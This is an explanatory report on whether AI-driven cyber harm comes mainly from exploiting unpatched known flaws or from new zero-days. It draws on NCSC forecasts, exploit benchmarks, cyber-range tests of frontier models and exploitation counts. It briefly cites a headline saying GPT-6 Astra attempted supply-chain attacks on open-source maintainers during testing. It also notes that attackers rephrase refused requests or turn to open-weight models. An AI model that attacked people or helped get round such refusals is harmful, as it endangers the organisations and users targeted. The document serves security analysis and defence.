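# Is AI cyber harm mainly mass exploitation of unpatched systems rather than novel zero-days?

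## The two views and the forecasts behind them

Nearly all software contains flaws, and some let an outsider read private data or take control of a machine. For decades, finding these flaws and writing code to exploit them took rare skills. Language models now do much of this work. They read source code and test guesses about where it breaks. When they work as AI agents (models that run tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction), they can also carry an attack from one machine to the next.

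Analysts disagree about where most AI cyber harm will come from. Some expect AI chiefly to multiply attacks on old flaws that already have fixes, harming hospitals, factories and small organisations that have not installed those fixes. Others worry more about previously unknown flaws. A government that expects most harm to come from old flaws will spend on updates and on replacing old equipment, while one more worried about new flaws will focus on who may use the strongest models.

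### The life of a flaw

A flaw usually starts as a programmer's mistake and can sit in the code for years before anyone notices. A security researcher who finds it typically sends the software's maker technical details showing that it exists, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains. The maker then writes a patch, a software update that fixes the flaw, and the flaw normally gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed flaws. An attacker who finds the flaw first keeps it secret instead of reporting it.

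A patch protects a system only once it is installed. Every organisation that runs the software has to learn of the update, check that it will not break anything and install it on each machine. A system's exposure window is the time between a flaw's disclosure and the patching of that system. The window may last a day for a phone that updates itself, but a waterworks controller that operators are afraid to restart may remain exposed for as long as it is in use.

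An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to gain access or control. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet, often because the maker does not know about it. An n-day is a public flaw that has a fix but remains open wherever nobody has installed the fix. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has published several of the forecasts in this dispute. In the glossary of its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a zero-day becomes an n-day when the maker issues a fix.

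When a patch is released, the flaw changes from a zero-day to an n-day everywhere, but no machine is safer yet. Some are in more danger, because attackers can work out what the flaw was by comparing the software before and after the fix, a technique called patch comparison. Time-to-exploit, the time from a patch's release to the first observed attack, measures how quickly attackers do this. It is negative when attacks begin before the patch is released.

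Some flaws are hard to label. A maker that has stopped supporting a product may never fix a flaw in it. Strictly, that flaw stays a zero-day permanently, even if everyone knows about it and attackers treat it like any other old flaw.

Turning a flaw into a working exploit also takes further work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that an input which crashes a program may give an attacker no useful control, and that an exploit which works on a test machine may fail against a hardened one. It cites a 2024 price list on which the exploit buyer Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days. Those prices are for working, exclusive exploits, which are much rarer than bugs.

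### The n-day view and the zero-day view

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, has come close to stating the n-day view. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as blaming vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long" and denying that AI has invented new ways to attack. He was more specific in a lecture earlier in the year at RUSI, a defence think tank. According to RUSI's summary, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC assesses that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale across critical national infrastructure.

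The case for the n-day view is that known flaws take less work to exploit than new ones, and AI reduces that work further. An attacker starts with a public description of the flaw and usually a patch to study, then has to write a working exploit and find machines that are still vulnerable. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes how less skilled attackers could turn a published description into working code, and how AI could pick out vulnerable systems by checking the results of internet scans against other public records. Skilled attackers also have reason to use known flaws. Martin reports that the NCSC's annual review found that even state-linked hacks often exploited flaws for which victims had been slow to install available patches.

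Horne's position is still a little wider than the n-day view. The November warning was about tolerated flaws that attackers can now discover as well as exploit, and undiscovered flaws have no patch. Horne blames neglect, which leaves both known flaws unpatched and other flaws undiscovered.

The zero-day view holds that patching cannot protect an organisation from a flaw its supplier doesn't know about, even if it installs every update within the hour. Damage from n-days is limited by the number of organisations that are slow to patch, and they can reduce it by catching up. A zero-day in a cloud platform or an operating system also reaches organisations that patch promptly, including firms on which thousands of others depend. Until recently, the scarcity of zero-days gave some protection, since few teams could find them and a working exploit cost millions, but that protection would disappear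 if AI made them plentiful.

Sources that emphasize zero-days are easier to find than sources that rank them as the main cause of harm. The UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) dwelt on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic that had found thousands of zero-days across major operating systems. New Zealand's NCSC's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) warns that attackers can use newly found flaws at greater speed and scale than before. Both describe a capability and a risk, but neither clearly forecasts that zero-days will do most of the damage.

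The two dangers are also linked, because once a software maker patches a zero-day that AI has found, the flaw becomes an n-day for every customer who does not install the patch. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers hidden flaws in quick succession.

### Two questions in one dispute

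Arguments about n-days and zero-days often confuse whether a fix for the flaw exists with whether the target has good defences. A hospital with no security staff and a bank with a round-the-clock security team can run the same software with the same flaw. Answering the two questions separately gives four possible situations.

| | Weakly defended target | Well defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **N-day (a fix exists)** | The machine stays open for months or years. This is the centre of the n-day view. | The machine is open for hours or days, and the outcome depends on who moves faster after the patch. |
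| **Zero-day (no fix exists)** | A cheap flaw in obscure software that nobody has searched. | An expensive exploit against a browser, phone or cloud service. This is the centre of the zero-day view. |

Cheap zero-days in obscure software fit neither view neatly. Examples of such software are a booking system that one small company wrote for a few hundred clinics, or the web page engineers use to configure an old industrial device. Elite teams ignored it because nobody would pay them enough to look. Searching now costs less. Pesoli and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that one Mythos Preview campaign cost at most about $830 per reported finding. This figure is only a rough guide, because a reported finding is not an exploit and the campaign's target was a mature operating system. But at a similar cost, a criminal group could afford to search software whose exploits no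 broker would offer to buy.

A patching drive does not help here, because no patches exist. Restricting the strongest models may not help much either, if the code is so poor that weaker models can exploit it. Cutting the system off from the internet does help, and the NCSC gave roughly that advice in December 2026. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a news report on the agency's post, says organisations should plan to replace or remove any internet-facing system they cannot scan, patch or monitor.

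Many attackers don't need a software flaw. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 breach figures, in which attackers first got in by exploiting flaws in 20% of breaches, using stolen or misused credentials in 22% and phishing in 16%. They argue that attackers choose the easiest reliable way to reach their goal, so making flaws easier to find does not directly lead to more successful attacks. The same reasoning weakens a careless version of the n-day view, because if organisations patched everything tomorrow, some attackers would buy passwords instead.

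### What "mainly" could mean

Someone who says that AI harm comes mainly from n-days might be counting flaws, victims or damage, and the answers can differ.

Exploited n-days outnumber exploited zero-days. The security firm VulnCheck, whose figures Pesoli and colleagues cite, identified 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. Attackers had used 28.96% of them on or before the day the CVE appeared, and the first known exploitation of the other 71% or so came later. The 29% only roughly approximates the share of zero-days, since a flaw can be patched before its CVE appears. Google counted 90 zero-days exploited that year.

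A count of victims depends on mass exploitation, the use of one exploit against many organisations, usually whichever ones are reachable and vulnerable. N-days suit this well because they stay unpatched for so long. But a zero-day in a product that thousands of organisations expose to the internet works just as well until the patch arrives, and perhaps better, since all of those organisations are vulnerable.

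Damage is the hardest to add up because a single case can account for so much of it. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports an estimate that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from one attack in 2025. An attack on Poland's energy grid that December could have cut power to 500,000 people if it had worked. A few events of that size could do more damage than a very large number of small break-ins, and the public record may miss some of them. Pesoli and colleagues note that attackers tend to use their best exploits on targets that never appear in ordinary breach statistics.

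N-days' share of all attacks is also a poor measure of how much harm AI has added, because N-days caused a great deal of damage before language models existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI has so far mostly sped up or scaled existing methods of attack. It also warns that a rise in recorded attacks could reflect AI assistance or better detection.

### The NCSC's forecasts

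The NCSC words its forecasts according to a fixed scale, the probability yardstick of the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. Each phrase stands for a range, with gaps left between the ranges on purpose:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
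| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

In its January 2024 report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of attacks over the next two years, mostly by improving methods that attackers already used. It expected the largest gains in social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. It expected less skilled criminals to benefit most there, and said their easier access would likely add to ransomware, in which attackers lock up a victim's data and demand payment.

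Exploits had a small part in that forecast. The agency expected AI to bring a moderate gain in malware and exploits for novices, from a low base, a minimal gain for organised crime and mid-ranking states, and a realistic possibility of some gain for the most capable states. It did expect patching in time to get harder, because AI would help attackers find vulnerable devices. The forecast largely left out the danger from zero-days, because it assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, and the NCSC said such a breakthrough could matter for zero-day development in particular.

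By May 2025 the NCSC's emphasis had moved to AI-assisted research into flaws and exploits, which it judged highly likely to produce the most significant AI development in cyber. It expected that AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027, leading to more attacks on systems without security updates. The time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The agency singled out operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power grids, where security is poor.

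The agency judged it highly likely that AI would make skilled actors who can adapt models or build their own better at discovering and exploiting zero-days. The yardstick's phrases, "almost certain" for n-days and "highly likely" for zero-days, express how sure the agency is that each change will happen. They don't rank the two dangers, because a change with an 85% chance can do far more harm than one with a 97% chance.

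In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC also predicted a divide. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, so it considered it almost certain that a large proportion of systems would fall behind those keeping pace with the threat. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an IBM survey in which organisations that used security AI and automation extensively saved an average of more than $2 million per breach. These organisations probably had better security to begin with, so AI may account for only part of the saving. The same paper extends the idea of a divide to whole countries.

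In 2025, the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. Attackers have since run the first operations in which AI worked without human direction, although it is debatable whether those count as advanced.

The NCSC updated its outlook in 2026, and its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extends the forecast to 2028. Constantin reports two judgements from the annual review, published on 3 November: attackers will highly likely use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, and China, Russia and other states will highly likely be using AI routinely in cyber operations by then. Neither judgement depends on which kind of flaw attackers exploit. According to Martin, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in flaws found.

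Four weeks later the agency went further, after two models had broken into a simulated company network with no planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies, it said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise a proportion of UK enterprise networks, particularly those that fall short of the agency's basic security standards. It also cautioned that the result did not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The forecast depends on how well the target is defended and leaves open whether the flaws used would be old or new.

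### Does AI favour attack or defence?

The forecasts build on an older debate about whether attackers or defenders gain more when both get better tools. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that the answer depends on how much effort both sides already put in. In their model of attacks on software, extra effort from both sides helps the attacker when effort is low and the defender when it is high.

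As attackers and defenders get equally better at finding flaws, the attacker's chance of success can first rise and then fall. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side, working independently, finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw the defender missed, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰. The attacker succeeds 61% of the time when p is 0.1 and 94% of the time when p is 0.5. When p is 0.99, the success rate falls to about 9%, because the defender also finds nearly every flaw.

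This result is hopeful for zero-days in major software, whose makers have the resources to search until few flaws remain. But the calculation counts a flaw as closed once the defender has found it. If an organisation does not install patches, more searching by the maker can leave it worse off, because each discovery adds to the publicly known flaws open on its machines.

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) breaks the question into many effects in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), rather than giving a single verdict. The effects range from software hardening to attackers' incentives, and some favour attack while others favour defence. On that approach, AI could make browser zero-days rarer while making n-day attacks on small firms more common.

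In their 2025 essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, the security specialists Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier expected AI agents to transform attacks, but also described how defence might catch up. Organisations could search for flaws continuously, and networks could eventually repair running software without waiting for its maker to issue a fix. Such repair would reduce both dangers for anyone able to adopt it, but the organisations at the centre of the n-day view are the least likely to be able to.

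Pesoli and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is repair. Their cost model splits work on flaws into generating candidate reports, validating them, proving impact, preparing a fix, and getting it reviewed and shipped. AI has made generating reports cheap, but much of the rest still depends on people. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched the Firefox browser, it produced 112 reports, of which 22 were real vulnerabilities, so reviewers handled about five reports for each one. At half an hour to two hours per report and $100 to $250 an hour, checking alone would cost between $5,600 and $56,000. Pesoli and colleagues assume these rates only to show that checking can cost as much as running the model. Their conclusion adds a second source of exploitable flaws to the n-day view, namely flaws that someone has found but that still await a fix or its installation.

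Two mathematical models reach compatible results. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats an organisation as a network of connected systems with a limited capacity for repairs, and finds that discovering flaws faster is not enough to defend it. Resilience comes to depend on how fast the organisation repairs flaws, whether it first fixes those attackers are likely to use, and how far it loosens the links between systems. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on repair alone. In its numerical example, AI speeds up both attack and patching, discovery becomes the limiting step, and the number of exploits grows without bound. Defenders who patch quickly still lose if they learn of flaws too slowly, so better patching does not remove this part of the concern about zero-days.

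Early evidence does not yet show whether defenders' discoveries leave attackers with fewer zero-days. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected firms early access to its strongest model to search their own products for flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds that attackers had not been using the additional flaws these firms disclosed, and that the number of zero-days in the firms' products did not change. Before the project began, attackers had already largely developed the zero-days they used between April and September 2026. The firms also see only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year.

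## Controlled tests of AI on known and unknown flaws

### The 2024 experiment

Much of the experimental case for the n-day view goes back to a small study of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 publicly known flaws (called "one-day" or "n-day") in open-source software, mostly in websites and web applications. They ran the vulnerable software in a sandbox and gave the model a browser, a terminal, web search and the public description of each flaw. The program that turned the model into an agent was 91 lines long.

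GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when it had their descriptions and five tries at each. Single tries succeeded 40% of the time, which put the cost of a working exploit at about $8.80, compared with an estimated $25 for a human expert. Nine weaker models exploited none of the flaws. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one (7%).

That gap closely fitted the n-day view, because an attacker with such a model could exploit flaws that other people had found but would rarely find a new one. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it.

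Their own data complicate that conclusion, because GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in a third of cases without the descriptions, yet exploited only one of those five. The descriptions must therefore have helped with more than finding the flaw. The agent also tended to stick to one type of attack even when it failed, which was a weakness of the 91-line program as much as of the model. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the same group later used teams of agents that shared what they learned, and these teams could exploit flaws unknown to them.

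Fifteen flaws is a small sample, but the gap is too wide to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 62% to 96% with the descriptions and from about 1% to 30% without them. The choice of flaws is a bigger problem. The researchers used only open-source software that they could get running, and five of the 15 flaws involved cross-site scripting, a common and fairly simple kind of web flaw. GPT-4 had not memorised most of the answers, since 11 of the flaws became public after its training data ended and it exploited nine of those. But the agent could search the web, where it may have found exploits that other people had published.

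### Later tests on known flaws

Later researchers repeated the comparison on other software. CVE-Bench, a 2025 set of real web-application flaws, offers each task with or without a description of the flaw and labels the version without one "zero-day". The label is misleading because these flaws are public and have fixes, so a model that solves such a task has found a known flaw without help.

*CyberEvolver* (2026) compiles CVE-Bench scores. In the original study, the best agents exploited 12.5% of the flaws when given a description of the flaw and 10% without one. Faults in the benchmark had inflated one of the best results, which fell from roughly 57.5% to 12.5% after auditors corrected them.

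*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on 15 real web applications with 110 flaws. The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks, and 33.0% with more concrete hints. The most detailed hints named the vulnerable pages and the type of flaw on each.

| Test | Success with more information | Success with less | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
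| Fang and colleagues, 2024 | 87% | 7% | 13 to 1 |
| CVE-Bench, 2025 | 12.5% | 10% | 1.25 to 1 |
| AgentCyberRange web tasks, 2026 | 33.0% | 16.1% | 2 to 1 |

The three rows do not form a trend, because the tests used different software, models and hints, and the CVE-Bench agents failed nearly every task in both conditions. Still, neither later test showed a gap close to the thirteenfold one found in 2024.

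Other benchmarks give the model a known flaw and ask for a complete exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 such tasks, built from real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Each task starts from an input that triggers the flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the tasks, or 17%, in two hours each, with some of the software's defences switched off. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 15. In another 69 cases Mythos Preview took control through a different flaw from the one it had been given, so the benchmark partly tested finding flaws as well as exploiting known ones.

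*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, which asks agents to reproduce known flaws. Reproducing a flaw means triggering it, which is much easier than exploiting it, so a high score is weak evidence of how many of those flaws a model could use in an attack.

Cheng and colleagues also report on ExploitBench, which gives the model a vulnerable copy of V8 together with the patch. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of 41 flaws. No other model tested under the same conditions gained full control for any of them.

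By the autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but MindFort, a security vendor, says that run covered 20 flaws, so the two scores may not be comparable. OpenAI also rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, and the result on that version is more useful. Astra scored 39.0% on it and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Memorization may explain part of the drop from 100% to 39.0%. *CWE-bench* (2026) objects to tests built on public CVEs for this reason, since the fixes may be in a model's training data. The newer flaws could also be harder. The lower figure matters more for forecasting attacks, because a flaw is most useful to an attacker in the first weeks after its patch, when many machines are still unpatched and nobody has written much about it.

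### Why a known flaw is easier

A patch or public advisory narrows the search for a flaw. An operating system has millions of lines of code, and a patch may change ten of them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs searching the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Knowing where to look would have cut the cost of finding that flaw by a factor of up to 400, though this somewhat overstates the saving because the other runs produced several dozen more findings.

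An attacker who starts from a patch also knows that the flaw exists. If an attempt fails, the method was wrong, so it makes sense to try again. Someone who searches unexamined code and finds nothing can't tell whether they missed a flaw or there was none to find.

The description also helps in checking success because it states what should go wrong. A tester can run the same input on the software before and after the fix and compare the results. A model that can check its own work can make many attempts and discard the failures.

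Some unknown flaws share this last advantage. When a program mishandles its memory, standard tools detect the error automatically, whether or not anyone has seen the flaw before. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on such flaws partly for this reason. These tools don't detect logic flaws, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, so the team had no near-perfect way to confirm the model's findings for them. A public description should therefore help most with logic flaws, which are common in web applications, the kind of software that Fang and colleagues mostly tested.

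In heavily defended software, exploiting a flaw may be harder than finding it. Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. The newer Mythos Preview, starting from the same flaws, succeeded 181 times. Opus 4.6 had more trouble exploiting flaws than finding them, the reverse of what Fang and colleagues had found with GPT-4.

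### Searching for unknown flaws

Google's Big Sleep, an agent from its DeepMind and Project Zero teams, was an early sign that models could find new flaws in important software. In November 2024 Google announced that the agent had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database engine used in most phones and browsers, before the faulty code reached an official release. In July 2025 Google credited the agent with finding a second SQLite flaw, which it believed attackers already knew about and were preparing to use.

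In the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested AI systems on repairing flaws as well as finding them. Seven teams' automated systems searched real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for them. The average task cost about $152.

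Individuals could do this too, though with more false alarms. In 2025, the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. When he tested o3 on a similar flaw he had already found, it found it in 8 of 100 runs and raised false alarms in 28, so someone still had to know enough to tell the real reports from the false ones.

In Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues write that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. Many copies of the model each took a different file, read the code, ran the program to test their guesses and wrote a report. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw in the evening and had a working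 exploit the next morning.

The examples vary in how dangerous they are. The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely, but not take it over. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg would be hard to exploit. The most serious public case was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, which let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server that shared files in a certain way. Mythos Preview found that flaw and wrote the exploit with no human help after the first request.

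The model found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them remotely because of the kernel's several layers of defence. It did write nearly a dozen exploits, each combining two to four flaws, that give an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. These exploits require existing access to the machine, so they would help an attacker who had already broken in.

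Outsiders could check little of this in April because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet and Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of its reports so it could later prove it had them. Human experts who reviewed 198 of the reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, which makes a large overall error unlikely.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on known flaws. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable from 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, and wrote working exploits for more than half of the 40. One exploit took half a day and cost less than $1,000. The team could not rule out that the model had memorized something about these flaws, but considered it unlikely because its exploits for new flaws were just as sophisticated.

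Other systems now find zero-days too. In the AgentCyberRange tests, agents found real flaws that Liu and colleagues had not known about, including one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, that let an attacker write files to the machine running it. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own. It was the first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, which OpenAI defines as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

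The security firm Irregular tested the same model and was more reserved about hardened targets. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It averaged 100% on individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol. OpenAI and Irregular used different tests and may not mean the same thing by "hardened".

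AI can now both exploit known flaws and find new ones, although in 2024 it was still reasonable to claim that it couldn't find new ones. Any argument that AI cyber harm comes mainly from mass exploitation of unpatched systems therefore has to rest on cost, speed and the number of vulnerable targets.

### Attacks on simulated networks

After breaking into one program, an intruder usually still has to explore the network, collect passwords and move from machine to machine. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models' ability to do this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the models attack without human help.

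The AI Security Institute's first range, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The model began with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and was not penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

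In the same tests, Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6. In February the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

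The designers of both ranges had planted a route to the goal, which made the task easier. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. All completed runs by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. No security team was watching this range either, and a set-up mistake gave the model a head start.

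The Zero Energy result shows that a model can find its own way through a network with decent controls, which helps attackers whichever kind of flaw they used to get in. The fact that nobody planted the route does not alone make the result evidence for the zero-day view, because an unplanned route can run through a badly configured server or a reused password as well as through an unknown flaw.

### From a working exploit to mass exploitation

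Carlini and colleagues explicitly infer harm from models' ability. They write that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from n-days, and that the only thing delaying mass exploitation after disclosure is the time an attacker needs to turn the patch into an exploit. If so, a model that does this in half a day removes the last obstacle to mass exploitation.

But an attacker also has to find vulnerable machines, reach them, avoid being cut off and use the access. Many old flaws have had a published, working exploit for years, so AI adds little there. VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, few compared with the tens of thousands added to the CVE catalogue that year. Some of the unexploited flaws were too hard to exploit, but many were probably not worth the trouble.

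The price of an exploit also matters less when it works on many machines, because the attacker pays it only once. Suppose an exploit costs $1,000 to develop. If it works on 10,000 machines, an AI that wrote it for free would save the attacker only ten cents per victim. If only 20 organisations run the software, the saving would be $50 per victim, which could make the attack worthwhile for the first time. On this reasoning, AI would add more new victims among users of little-used software than among users of widely used products.

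Writing exploits faster leaves organisations exposed for longer, even when they use famous products. If an organisation installs patches 30 days after release and attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, it is open to attack for 10 days. If attackers need only one day, it is open for 29, even though it patches as quickly as before. This is the best argument from the tests for expecting more n-day attacks, and it doesn't depend on AI being bad at finding zero-days.

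Attackers also need a model that will help them. The institute switched off the safeguards for the Zero Energy runs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests that try to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can rephrase a refused request or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside its developer's control. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and the gap later narrowed.

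None of these experiments can show which flaws attackers would choose, because the testers chose the targets. A criminal with Mythos Preview could turn a recent patch into an exploit or look for a new flaw in a product that thousands of firms expose to the internet. The UK government has also cautioned that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real-world use.

The absence of live defenders in these tests is a serious gap when the question is whether AI can break into a well-defended bank. In AgentCyberRange, where some networks had defences, agents entered decoy machines and left warning signs behind, and Irregular's scores for evasion hardly changed from one OpenAI model to the next. The gap matters less for a small clinic, which often has nobody watching its network at night, so the test conditions are fairly close to real ones.

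## What attackers have done with AI

### Counting exploited flaws

In real attacks, unlike in tests, the attackers choose the targets. One large set of records is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). According to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, the group counted 141 flaws that became public and came under attack in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. Dividing the totals by the number of months and subtracting the zero-days gives the n-days:

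| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Zero-days | about 8 | about 11 | about 3 |
| N-days | about 2.6 | about 6.6 | about 4 |

N-days, which are flaws already publicly known, account for about 57% of the growth in exploited flaws from 2025 to 2026. This favours the view that AI cyber harm comes mainly from mass exploitation of unpatched systems. But zero-days still make up about 62% of the flaws exploited in 2026, down from 76% in 2025.

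The 57% is uncertain because Google rounded its averages. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) gives the group's earlier count of 90 zero-days in 2025, or 7.5 a month. With that starting figure, n-days and zero-days each account for about half of the growth. If the 2026 zero-day average could also be anywhere from 10.5 to 11.5, the n-day share of the growth could be anywhere from 43% to 57%. It is safer to say that n-days grew proportionally faster, since they more than doubled while zero-days rose by less than half.

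Google's researchers attribute the increase to "rapid, targeted weaponization of high-risk exploits" for n-days, which are flaws already publicly disclosed, rather than to a flood of new zero-days (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Google*). The number of exploited flaws that the group rates as high risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in eight months. The researchers raise the possibility that attackers find it easier to have AI study patches than to search for zero-days. Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, because monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

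### What the counts leave out

Google's figures count each flaw once, whether attackers used it against one embassy or 400 schools.

The figures also leave out flaws disclosed in earlier years, which are all n-days, so they make n-days look rarer than they are. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, plots attempted attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks. In the first week of September 2026, attackers were still trying to exploit flaws from 2018 and 2019 in Fortinet and Citrix network equipment.

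A flaw first exploited as a zero-day also remains classified as one after it is patched. Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public. All 90 on its list for 2025 now have patches, but attacks on organisations that have not installed them do not add to the n-day count. The opposite error is also likely, because zero-days that no one has noticed are left out of the count.

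Estimates of the share of flaws that attackers exploit differ widely, probably largely because firms count different things. Google's figure for 2026 is 0.23%, or 141 out of roughly 61,000, while VulnCheck's is near 1.4%, according to a November 2026 report by the technology site Clubic. VulnCheck draws on many outside reports, and its count of 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025 included older flaws first exploited that year. Google's count of 127 covered flaws disclosed in 2025 whose exploitation its own researchers had recorded. VulnCheck's 2025 count is seven times Google's, close to the sixfold gap between the two percentages.

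Neither percentage is a good measure of danger. Attackers had hardly any time to exploit flaws disclosed in August before Google stopped counting, so the 2026 share will probably rise. The number of published CVEs has also grown partly because more organisations are now allowed to issue them, so Zero Day Clock does not calculate exploited flaws as a share of published ones.

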